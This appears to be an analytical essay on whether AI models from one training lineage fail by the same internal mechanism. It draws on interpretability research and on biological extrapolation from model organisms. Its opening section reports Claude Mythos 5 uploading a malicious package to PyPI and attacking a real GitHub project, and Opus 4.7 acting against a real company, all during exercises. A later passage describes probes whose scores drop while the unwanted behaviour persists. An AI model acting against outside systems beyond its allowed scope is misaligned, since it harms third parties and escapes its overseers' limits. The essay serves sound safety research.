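# Shared training lineage as evidence that two AI model versions fail by the same mechanism

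## The inference from shared training to a shared cause of failure

The presumption of shared mechanism is the default belief that, when one version of an AI model fails, a related version fails for the same internal reason. Investigators presume this because developers release models in families. One version may start from another's trained parameters, or it may be trained from scratch with the same data and procedure. The training history that connects two versions is their lineage. Biologists reason similarly when they expect two related species to share a mechanism inherited from a common ancestor.

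In the typical case, version A of a model has done something harmful, and its developer knows or suspects why. Version B, from the same line, is already used in customers' products. Before anyone has studied B's internals, the developer has to decide whether to withdraw B, apply the repair that worked on A, or leave B alone. The right choice depends on whether the cause of A's failure is also present in B.

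Anthropic faced a problem of this kind in 2026, when its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The upload happened during a cybersecurity exercise in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and 15 outside systems installed the package. Anthropic then ran several models through a simulated replica of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was pushing the models toward misbehavior, so the absolute rates are probably too high. In another incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began that attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript,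 against 0% to 13% for three other models.

The newer models therefore fail less often, but failure rates cannot show whether their remaining failures have the same source as those of Mythos 5. Anthropic searched its training history for the cause of the biased reasoning in the PyPI incident and found no single root cause.

### How one version gives rise to another

A language model predicts what comes next in a text using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. A pretraining run is one complete instance of this process, from the random weights to the final saved copy, or checkpoint, and it produces the base model.

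A base model only continues text. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training shifts the model toward the preferred answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a reward signal scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

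A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two pretraining runs with the same architecture, data and procedure can still end in different weights if their seeds differ. Quantization reduces the memory a model needs without a new training run, by storing the finished weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16.

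Whether one model inherits weights from the other matters a great deal. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies model families with inherited weights. For instance, Meta made a chat version of the base model Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek made a reasoning version by fine-tuning the same base on samples curated with a stronger model, a technique known as distillation. Both versions inherited the base model's weights. If a developer instead repeats a training recipe from a new random start, the resulting model inherits no weights but still belongs to the lineage.

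Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. B's starting parameters have already been shaped by earlier training if it inherited weights, but are a fresh random draw if it was trained by repeating the recipe. The version number alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

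Habits can also pass from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which it would have been correct to presume that a successor would inherit a quirk. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often because a reward signal, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, scored creature metaphors too highly. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but the habit spread to responses without it. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 had already started training, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the creature words. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did.

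### What a mechanism is

OpenAI found a cause in the models' training history. A mechanism here means the interacting parts inside a finished model that produce a given behavior.

Each layer of a model computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Components called attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones. A circuit is a set of components that researchers have shown to carry out a particular computation together. Trott discusses one, the induction circuit, as a good candidate for a mechanism that many models share. It combines two kinds of attention head. One kind attends to the immediately preceding word, and the other uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appeared a page ago and the text now reaches "Marie", the circuit makes "Curie" more likely.

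Some mechanisms work through a direction, a vector in the activations that tracks or controls a property. Tsatsos computes a "safety direction" by subtracting a model's average activation over safe prompts from its average over unsafe ones. Researchers often train a linear probe to read such properties. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose only input is the model's activations.

Two models trained with the same faulty reward could develop different circuits, and models with different training histories could develop much the same circuit. Finding the faulty reward in both models' histories is good evidence that both will misbehave, but weaker evidence about the mechanism in either one.

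### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. A fails by mechanism M.
2. A and B share a lineage.
3. Models that share a lineage usually keep their mechanisms.
4. Nothing done between A and B altered or masked M.

So B probably fails by M.

Premise 1 requires a diagnosis, which a record of failures does not provide. In the Mythos 5 case, M is little more than a placeholder, so the presumption gives an investigator reason to expect similar conduct from a related model but no indication of where in that model to look. Premise 2 can be checked against records, although the developer may be the only one who has them.

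The inference depends mostly on premise 3, a generalization about models, and research on it is at an early stage. Trott concludes that the field lacks clear principles for generalizing a mechanistic finding from one model to another, and hopes for a "phylogeny" of models that would predict which pairs share which mechanisms.

Premise 4 concerns the particular history between A and B. Further training can weaken a mechanism or rebuild it. Anthropic compared two branches that it had trained from one checkpoint of Mythos 5, taken midway through reinforcement learning. The checkpoint had a median score of 6 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse. The branch that became the released model ended at 4, and the other branch, which trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, ended at 2. These scores measure behavior and do not show what changed inside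 the models, but the last stretch of training was enough to give two very closely related models different scores.

Masking is harder to notice. M is still present in B, but another mechanism hides it, cancels it or changes its effect. When OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 had the goblin habit, it added an instruction to its coding tool Codex that suppresses mentions of the creatures, and published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want them back. A test of Codex with the instruction in place could find few goblins whether or not the habit remained in the weights.

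Doubt accumulates across the premises even when each one looks fairly safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an investigator is certain of the lineage, is 80% confident in the diagnosis of A, believes that 90% of closely related pairs keep a mechanism of this kind, and is 80% confident that nothing between the two versions altered or masked it. If these judgments are independent, the argument supports its conclusion with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%.

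An investigator might skip the last two premises and reason from relatedness alone. Trott describes this habit in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Steel calls it simple induction, which means carrying a causal finding over unless there is an explicit reason not to. A person who knows little about B will also know of few differences between B and A, so ignorance makes the inference look safer. Relatedness is often not enough, and the investigator needs further evidence that the relevant mechanisms match.

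Getting that evidence raises a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. If showing that B shares M requires working out B's mechanism completely, the finding on A is unnecessary. The presumption is useful only if some check on B takes less work than a full diagnosis and can still reveal a difference that matters.

### Same failure, same inputs, same cause

People who say that B "has the same problem" as A may mean that B fails too, that B fails on the same inputs, or that B fails for the same internal reason.

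It is easiest to establish that B fails too, because this only requires testing B's behavior. Showing that B fails on the same inputs requires comparing the two models prompt by prompt, and close relatives can look very alike in this comparison. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models failed to refuse each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. These rates correlate at 0.984 between post-trained copies of one pretraining run and at 0.811 when the pretraining seed differs.

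Agreement of that kind is still agreement in behavior. Two models can fail on the same prompt because the prompt is hard, and the computation that goes wrong may differ between them. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) makes this point about safety tests, where an unsafe answer shows that a safeguard failed but not which part of the internal process the prompt disturbed. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) makes the more general claim that matching outputs are no evidence of how either system produced them. Models can also share a mechanism without sharing a failure, since under masking B can contain M and not fail.

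Two of the incidents Anthropic investigated involved the same failure but, on the evidence so far, different reasons for it. Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 both attacked real outside systems during exercises that should have been closed. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 mostly treated the internet around it as a simulation. When researchers replayed the incident with an added line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Opus 4.7 had recognized its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added a domain record confirming that the company was real, Opus 4.7 still acted against it in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut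 the figure to 23%.

A developer who had studied only Mythos 5 might have concluded that clear labels on real systems would fix the problem, but those labels would have done almost nothing for Opus 4.7. The evidence is limited to the models' written reasoning and edits to transcripts, which can show which assumption an action depended on but not the circuit behind it. Anthropic also describes recklessness in both cases, so the two failures may have something in common when described more broadly.

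If B fails for the same internal reason as A, an investigator can apply the diagnosis of A to B, and a repair aimed at M has a good chance of working. If B fails for a different reason, the repair may not work, and a developer who ships it without testing it would then wrongly believe that the problem was fixed.

The same issue arises with warning signs, such as when a probe on A's activations warns of trouble and the developer wants to run it on B without retraining it. Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests unchanged from each of four base models to two successors. Tsatsos measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. On the main test set, AUC rose or fell by no more than 0.027, even though the safety direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

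Other work gives reasons for caution. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that a probe from one checkpoint can lose accuracy after the model changes, and concludes that a monitor built on it must be validated again against the model's output. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a worse outcome, in which a fixed probe's score falls while the unwanted behavior persists. An operator watching that score might wrongly conclude that the behavior had been fixed.

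Each premise can fail separately and has its own test. The meaning of premise 1 and the conclusion depends on what counts as the same mechanism, a question that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to answer without first interpreting either model. The comparison with biological descent bears on premises 2 and 3. Quantization, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning cast doubt on premise 4. A fresh pretraining run, at the same size or larger, tests premise 3 when the later model inherits no weights from the earlier one.

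## What it means for two models to have the same mechanism

Suppose an investigator has traced A's failure to the fourth attention head in layer 3. The fourth head in layer 3 of B may do something else entirely. An attention head works on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it, and copies information from each in proportion to its share. A layer runs many heads side by side and adds up their outputs, so shuffling the heads within a layer would not change the layer's output.

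The numbering of heads is therefore arbitrary, as Trott points out, and two models with the same architecture and training data can do the same job with different heads. If B inherited A's weights, its heads at least started out in the same places as A's, but if B was trained from a new random start, a description like "the fourth head in layer 3" does not carry over from A to B.

### Five ways for components to correspond

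Head numbers don't show which components correspond across model instances, so Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for matching them. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers identify cell types across animals by function, timing, connections and gene expression, even though the circuits vary. Induction heads, which perform the lookup in the induction circuit, satisfy four of the five axes.

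| Axis | What two components have in common | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Heads that do this job appear in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | They follow similar trajectories during training |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | They tend to sit at similar relative depths |
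| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | They depend on a head that attends to the preceding token |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Trott cites no evidence on this axis |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The others add confidence. Two heads that do the same job are more convincingly "the same" if they also form at the same time and have the same partners.

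Trott applied the developmental and positional axes to heads that attend to the token just before the current one. He used Pythia, a suite of open models with nine seeds at each of four sizes: 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He took checkpoints from 16 points in each model's training, ran them on sentences from ten English stories, and scored every head by the average share of a token's attention that goes to the previous token.

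In all 36 models, strong attention to the previous token emerged after around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The trajectories of models with the same size but different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models with different sizes averaged 0.95. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached a higher peak.

The location of these heads varied much more. Among the 14M models, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Locations also agreed little across model sizes, apart from some tendency toward the middle layers. The head numbers from one seed would therefore be a poor guide to where the heads are in another, even though the training recipe was identical.

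The study measured where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it does not test the functional axis. It also examined close to a best case for finding the same mechanism across training runs. Attending to the previous token is simple and useful to any language model, so training favors it in every run. Training may not favor the mechanism behind a rare failure in this way.

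### Patching activations from one model into another

Establishing that two components have the same function requires an intervention. In ordinary activation patching, a researcher runs one model on two inputs, copies the activations of a chosen component from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, extended this to two models. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and end with "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete. The test goes like this:

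1. Run the donor model on the prompt and record the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the recipient model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of its corresponding heads with the recorded ones.
3. Let the rest of the recipient finish the computation.
4. Compare the recipient's accuracy with its normal accuracy and with the donor's.

Here the donor models were fine-tuned versions of the recipient that tracked the boxes better. Patching in a donor's heads for retrieving the object's name made the recipient track the boxes as well as the donor did.

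A pass like this one shows that the patched heads carry the information that makes the difference, and that the recipient's later layers can use that information in the donor's encoding. Prakash and colleagues remark that this compatibility was not a given, since the two models could have encoded the information in different subspaces or at different scales. But a pass does not show that the two models produce the information in the same way, because the patch bypasses everything the recipient did to produce its own version. To test that, a researcher has to patch the earlier components as well.

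A failed patch is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the recipient may lack the mechanism or may have it in other heads or in a different encoding. Models from separate pretraining runs have no inherited weights in common, so there is little reason to expect their heads to correspond, and a failed patch between them is almost no evidence about whether they share a mechanism.

Using the same prompt for both models can also hide a successful patch, because if both already give the same answer, even a perfect patch changes nothing. Recording the donor on a different prompt avoids this, provided the prompt is chosen so that a successful patch should produce one particular new answer. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) builds a comparison method on such swaps and runs them in both directions.

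Both directions of patching matter when studying a failure. Suppose A fails on a prompt that B handles well. If patching A's activations into B makes B fail in the same way, B's later layers respond to the faulty signal as A's do, although B may never produce that signal on its own. If patching B's activations into A stops the failure, that is evidence that the fault in A lies in or before the patched components.

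### Carrying a direction from one model to another

The other direct test is to find a direction for a property in A's activations, use it in B as a probe or steering vector, and compare it with B's own direction for that property and with a random one. To probe, the researcher takes the dot product of the direction w with the activations h, which scores how strongly the property is present. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of w to h while the model runs and checks whether the output shifts.

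When B inherited A's weights, the direction may work unchanged in B, as it did when Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from base models to their successors. If the models are unrelated, a researcher first has to fit a mapping between their activation spaces, because each pretraining run produces its own coordinate system. The seventh number in one model's activations has no particular connection to the seventh number in the other's, and the two models may not even have the same number of activations.

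Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fed the same 12,800 neutral texts to both models in a pair and used regression to find a matrix M and an offset b such that h_B ≈ M h_A + b. A steering vector is a displacement, so the offset cancels and the vector δ becomes Mδ in model B. A probe has to travel by another route, because it is a rule for scoring activations. It needs the reverse mapping, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, which the researchers fitted separately. Substituting this into A's score gives

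w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + a constant,

so the probe to use in B is Nᵀw.

The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Probes carried from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that loss may come from the mappings between models, which fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than they fit neutral text.

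These three models come from different developers and share no inherited weights, yet the probes transferred well. A probe that works in B after a fitted mapping is therefore weak evidence that B got anything from A. Successful steering is better evidence of a shared mechanism because it shows that B's output depends on the direction. Even within one model, the direction that best detects truthfulness may not be the one that most affects answers. The best probe for truthfulness shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as a simpler direction did (the difference between the average activations for true and false answers), at the same level of side effects on unrelated text.

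Steering vectors also transfer between models of different sizes within a family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar transfer from small models to larger ones using a learned mapping.

A fitted mapping can also make two models seem more alike than they are. In model stitching, a researcher trains a mapping that feeds A's activations into the later layers of B, and the stitch succeeds if B then performs its task. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. According to Grant, one reason is that the mapping can use activity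 in A that has no effect on A's own behavior, and it only has to produce a few patterns that are good enough for B. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to standard stitching not accounting for which differences between inputs each model ignores.

Some precautions help. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their mappings without labels for truthfulness or sentiment, so the mappings could not have learned those concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests a fitted rotation on concepts left out of the fitting and compares it with a rotation fitted to deliberately mismatched pairs. If the mismatched rotation works equally well, the success came from the fitting procedure.

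When a direction carried over from model A fails in model B, B may not represent the property, B may represent it at another layer, or the mapping between the models may be inaccurate. An investigator can test the mapping by measuring how well it predicts B's activations on new text, including text about the property.

### One sum, two algorithms

Researchers can disagree about whether two mechanisms are the same even when they have full access to the models' internals. The best-known dispute is about very small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that they learn at least two different algorithms.

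Both algorithms begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The Clock algorithm then adds the two angles. This requires multiplying values from one input by values from the other, since cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and attention can supply the multiplication. Each candidate answer c gets the score

cos(w(a+b−c)),

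which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle, so the network only needs to work out which line it is on. On a 12-hour face, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both make 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line on opposite sides of the center. Finding the line takes absolute values but no multiplication, and the network's ordinary layers compute those easily. The score is now

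|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor shrinks toward zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the 12-hour face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the center, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it answered 32.8% of problems correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

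Complete networks of both types had perfect accuracy, so testing their answers could not have distinguished them. Zhong and colleagues did so with internal measures, such as how much the correct answer's score depends on a−b. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, while those with weak or fixed attention tended to use the Pizza. The attention strength at which this tendency switched depended on the network's width.

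Two later papers describe the same networks differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders: the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Each circle in the network narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave one. The paper compares Clock and Pizza to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue.

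In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the Clock arises in practice. They studied groups of neurons together instead of one by one, across 703 trained networks, and found nearly the same geometry with fixed attention as with learned attention. They also downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and both contained the flat disc of midpoints that is supposed to mark the Pizza.

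That reanalysis is strong evidence that the networks don't use two separate algorithms, at least in the first layer, where the difference should have shown up. Their parts are still not interchangeable, because one network has learned attention weights that a researcher could edit, while the other's attention is constant.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

A neuroscience study compared simulated circuits that had the same wiring but different settings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells. A pacemaker and two kinds of follower neuron fire in a fixed order to make this rhythm. The simulated circuit had three cells and seven synapses. The researchers combined five or six strengths for each synapse with five or six versions of each cell, which produced 20,250,000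 circuits.

About 20% of these circuits produced a rhythm with the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on the ranges of 15 features they had measured in 99 real lobsters, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) still passed. Some of these had almost identical rhythms even though every conductance the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three. Circuits with identical synapse strengths but different cells also produced very different rhythms.

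The synapse from one follower neuron to the other (LP to PY) was weak in nearly all the successful circuits, exceeding 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them, whereas the other six synapses ranged in strength from zero to the maximum. So a shared output can tightly constrain one part of a mechanism and leave the rest almost unconstrained.

These are simulations, and Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of model circuits can settle how much real ones vary. A later simulation study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also found loosely constrained parameters in circuits selected for similar timing, with seven of 15 spanning more than 94% of their allowed range. For comparing mechanisms, it is enough that two circuits with the same wiring diagram and the same behavior can respond differently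 to a change in one synapse.

### How much has to match

Whether two models have "the same mechanism" depends on how finely the investigator describes it. The lobster circuits have the same wiring diagram but different conductances. The addition networks both work by combining circles, but attention plays a different role in each. The right level of detail depends on what the investigator wants to do with the answer.

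If models A and B share a method, B probably shares the method's weak spot, whichever heads or neurons carry it out. That is enough for a general warning. For example, if a network adds by averaging points on a circle, it is worth testing on pairs of numbers whose points are nearly opposite. The network may still handle those pairs correctly, because additional circles can mask the weakness.

A detector needs a finer match, in which the property lies along a known direction at a known layer of B. That direction can be either A's own or one supplied by a fitted mapping. The rest of the circuit can differ, because a detector doesn't change the model. The detector still needs to be checked against B's behavior, since B may represent a property without acting on it.

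A repair that edits the model requires the most detailed match. B must have the same parts in known places, encode the information in the same way, and depend on those parts for the failure. For example, switching off a previous-token head by its number might work in one Pythia seed but disable an unrelated head in another. A steering vector carried from one model to another may have the right direction but too weak an effect, as with the one that kept only 44% of the normal effect. Correcting the training data or the reward doesn't require matching parts, but the developer then has to retrain B and test whether the failure is gone.

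## How biologists infer shared mechanisms from common ancestry

Biologists often study one species to learn about another that they cannot easily examine. Geneticists learned much of what they know about inheritance from fruit flies, and researchers test most new drugs on rats, dogs or monkeys before giving them to people. This works only if the two species share the relevant mechanism, and their descent from a common ancestor is one reason to expect that they do.

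Descent accounts for only some of the similarities between species. A trait is homologous in two species if both inherited it from their common ancestor. It is homoplastic if the ancestor lacked it and the two lines evolved it separately. For example, the bones of a bat's wing are homologous to those of a human arm, but bats and birds have wings that are homoplastic as wings, because their last common ancestor could not fly. Homoplastic traits can look alike and still work differently, since each line evolved the trait from its own starting point.

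### From living relatives to an ancestor, and forward again

In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie describe the inference from ancestry in two steps. The biologist first looks at living relatives of the target species. If they share a trait, their common ancestor probably had it too. The biologist then infers that the target species, which descends from that ancestor, probably kept the trait.

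One example is the colossal squid, which weighs around half a ton and lives so deep in the ocean that biologists have had no live specimen whose metabolism they could measure. In 2010, Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolic rate from the rates of smaller squid in the same family, the Cranchiidae, using a general model of metabolism to account for its size. The estimate implied that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in the southern oceans. They concluded that it probably floats in place and snags passing prey with the hooks on its arms and tentacles, rather than being the fast, aggressive hunter its size suggests.

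Only the estimate of the squid's metabolic rate depends on ancestry. The conclusion about hunting comes from comparing the squid with other predators, whether or not they are closely related to it. Levy and Currie use the case to show the form of the reasoning and take no position on whether Rosa and Seibel are right.

The first step, inferring the ancestor's trait from its relatives, goes wrong if the relatives evolved the trait separately. It is also weak if the biologist has studied only one relative, because the trait may have arisen in that relative's own line. The second step, inferring the target's trait from the ancestor's, goes wrong if the target's line has since lost or changed the trait. Studying more relatives helps with the first step but does little for the second, because a change in the target's own line doesn't show up in its relatives.

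Laboratory animals can also be unusual members of their group. Biologists choose them partly because they are easy to keep and breed. As Levy and Currie report, Bolker and Raff objected in 1997 that this favors species without common features such as complex life cycles.

Biologists also infer shared mechanisms from similar experimental results in different organisms. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses travel by studying an Atlantic squid's giant nerve fiber, whose membrane lets sodium and then potassium through. Earlier experiments had shown that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans and even algae, so Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that the basic mechanism might be the same in all of them. Levy and Currie call this circumstantial evidence and note that biologists often combine it with evidence of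 common ancestry.

### Why common ancestry is evidence

Similar things need not have a common cause, and philosophers such as Elliott Sober have asked what justifies historical scientists in assuming one. Levy and Currie answer that, for species, inheritance justifies the assumption. Organisms pass on their traits with high fidelity, so an ancestor's trait tends to persist in its descendants, and the ancestor is then the common cause of that trait in all of them. To reason this way, biologists must know which organisms descend from which ancestors. This is harder to establish for bacteria because they also pick up genes from unrelated microbes.

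Levy and Currie consider it usually safe to assume that the more basic a mechanism is to an organism's physiology or development, the less likely it is to change. Many other processes depend on a basic mechanism, so most changes to it do harm. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, which used fruit flies to work out the role of chromosomes in heredity, applied its findings to moths, pigeons, cats, rabbits and several plants. They were justified because sexual species inherit their basic genetic machinery from distant ancestors. The same reasoning would give much less support to a claim about a trait such as courtship behavior.

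Parkkinen and Williamson add in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* that common descent limits how far two species can diverge. Evolution can change a trait only by modifying the ancestral form piece by piece while keeping the organism viable. A trait is therefore likely to differ less between two species that inherited it from the same ancestor than between two that evolved it separately. But two descendants of one ancestor can still differ in medically important ways.

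Parkkinen and Williamson think this kind of argument works best for the components of a mechanism and can rarely establish what the whole mechanism will do inside a different body. They illustrate the difference with yeast, a very distant relative of humans. Yeast has two genes homologous to the human gene for HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme that cells need to make cholesterol. Statin drugs lower cholesterol by blocking this enzyme.

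In 2013, Maciejak and colleagues tested four statins on three kinds of yeast. Two kinds each carried one of the yeast genes, and the third carried the human gene. The cells responded to the drugs by increasing the activity of many genes in the same pathway, and experiments on human cells supported this finding. Tests on yeast can reveal side effects inside the cell, but they can't show whether a statin lowers a patient's cholesterol, because yeast has no blood and its pathway ends in ergosterol rather than cholesterol.

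### When relatedness is not enough

Inferring a shared mechanism from ancestry alone is a case of simple induction, which Daniel Steel criticizes. Trott highlights Steel's further criticism that simple induction gives no guidance once a researcher suspects a difference. Researchers nearly always need that guidance, because every laboratory animal differs from humans in some respects.

In *Animal Models of Human Disease*, Green discusses what LaFollette and Shanks call the modeler's phylogenetic fallacy, the uncritical assumption that evolutionary continuity implies similar causes. They think common ancestry can only suggest hypotheses about humans, which researchers must then test by other means. Marcel Weber is more optimistic, because lower-level mechanisms tend to be similar across species even when higher-level capacities differ. The yeast experiments fit Weber's view, but much of LaFollette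 and Shanks's caution still applies, since patients care about the outcome for the whole body.

Chimpanzees are a good test of whether related species share mechanisms because no living species is closer to humans, and about 99% of their protein-coding DNA overlaps with ours. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers infected chimpanzees with HIV and found that they did not develop the AIDS symptoms seen in people. Green adds that biologists later observed AIDS-like symptoms in wild chimpanzees infected with related viruses. So chimpanzees can get this kind of disease, but the HIV experiments were a poor guide to what HIV does in humans.

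Biologists can expect evolution to have conserved cell division, because cells have always had to divide. They have less reason to expect two species to respond alike to a synthetic drug that neither species' ancestors encountered. The responses may depend on conserved parts, but evolution has not selected for the responses themselves.

The researcher therefore needs evidence about the target species as well as its relatives. This brings back the extrapolator's circle, since researchers who had studied the mechanism thoroughly in humans would no longer need the rats. According to *Models and mechanisms*, an account of extrapolation that escapes the circle must explain how the inference can be sound when the species differ in causally relevant ways, and how researchers can judge an animal's suitability from limited information about the target.

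### Comparing only the stages likely to differ

Steel proposes comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism stage by stage in the animal, then compares the two species only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. Researchers use background knowledge to choose those stages. For instance, toxicologists know that species often process the same chemical differently, which can determine whether it causes cancer.

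Comparing two species at a late stage of a mechanism can save much of the work of checking earlier stages. Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and C causes the outcome, and A and B affect the outcome only through C. Any difference at A or B that matters to the outcome must then show up at C. If the species match at C, the researcher only has to check that C has the same effect in both. This fails if A or B also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses C.

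Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mold that grows on peanuts and other crops. Rats that eat it develop liver cancer, but a standard strain of laboratory mice developed no tumors even on a diet containing 150,000 parts per billion (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025, *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*). A diet containing 8 parts per billion caused liver tumors in 70% of rainbow trout within a year.

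People who eat more aflatoxin have a higher risk of liver cancer, but something else could have explained this correlation, and a trial that fed people aflatoxin would be unethical. Toxicologists therefore wanted to know whether humans respond like rats or like mice. They could not infer this from the evolutionary tree, because rats and mice are equally closely related to humans.

Aflatoxin B1 is not itself the form that does the damage. Liver enzymes first convert it into a highly reactive compound, which can attach to DNA and cause mutations. Other enzymes can stop this by joining the reactive compound to glutathione, a small protective molecule. Eaton and colleagues review measurements of both stages in liver extracts:

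| Stage | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of making the reactive compound (human = 1) | about 5 | about 3 | 1 |
| Rate of joining it to glutathione (rat = 1) | about 50 | 1 | little or none |

All three species carry out the first stage, and mice make the reactive compound fastest, but the second stage more than offsets this. In one comparison, the amount of aflatoxin bound to DNA in mouse livers was 1.2% of the amount in rat livers. A researcher who compared only the first stage would wrongly conclude that mice are in the most danger.

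Experiments that disabled the second stage confirmed its importance. When researchers depleted glutathione in mice, binding to DNA rose 30-fold. Mice that lacked the gene for the main detoxifying enzyme had 112 times as much DNA damage of this kind as normal mice. Humans detoxify the compound poorly, as rats do, so the rat is a better model than the mouse. Steel also points to later stages, where aflatoxin causes the same kind of mutation in rats and in lab-grown human cells.

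This avoids the circle convincingly, because the researchers never had to trace the whole path from aflatoxin to a tumor in a living person. They had a correlation in human populations, a demonstration that aflatoxin causes tumors in rats, and a comparison of human and rat tissue at the stages where mice and rats differ. Each would have been weak evidence about humans without the others.

The size of the effect is harder to extrapolate from rats to humans. According to Trott, Steel notes that rats had less aflatoxin bound to their DNA than humans did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in humans. But a newer review, *Aflatoxin B1*, reports that when liver cells from mice, rats and humans were compared, the rat cells had the most aflatoxin bound to DNA. Rats still resemble humans more than mice do, but biologists cannot use them to determine how large the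 human risk is.

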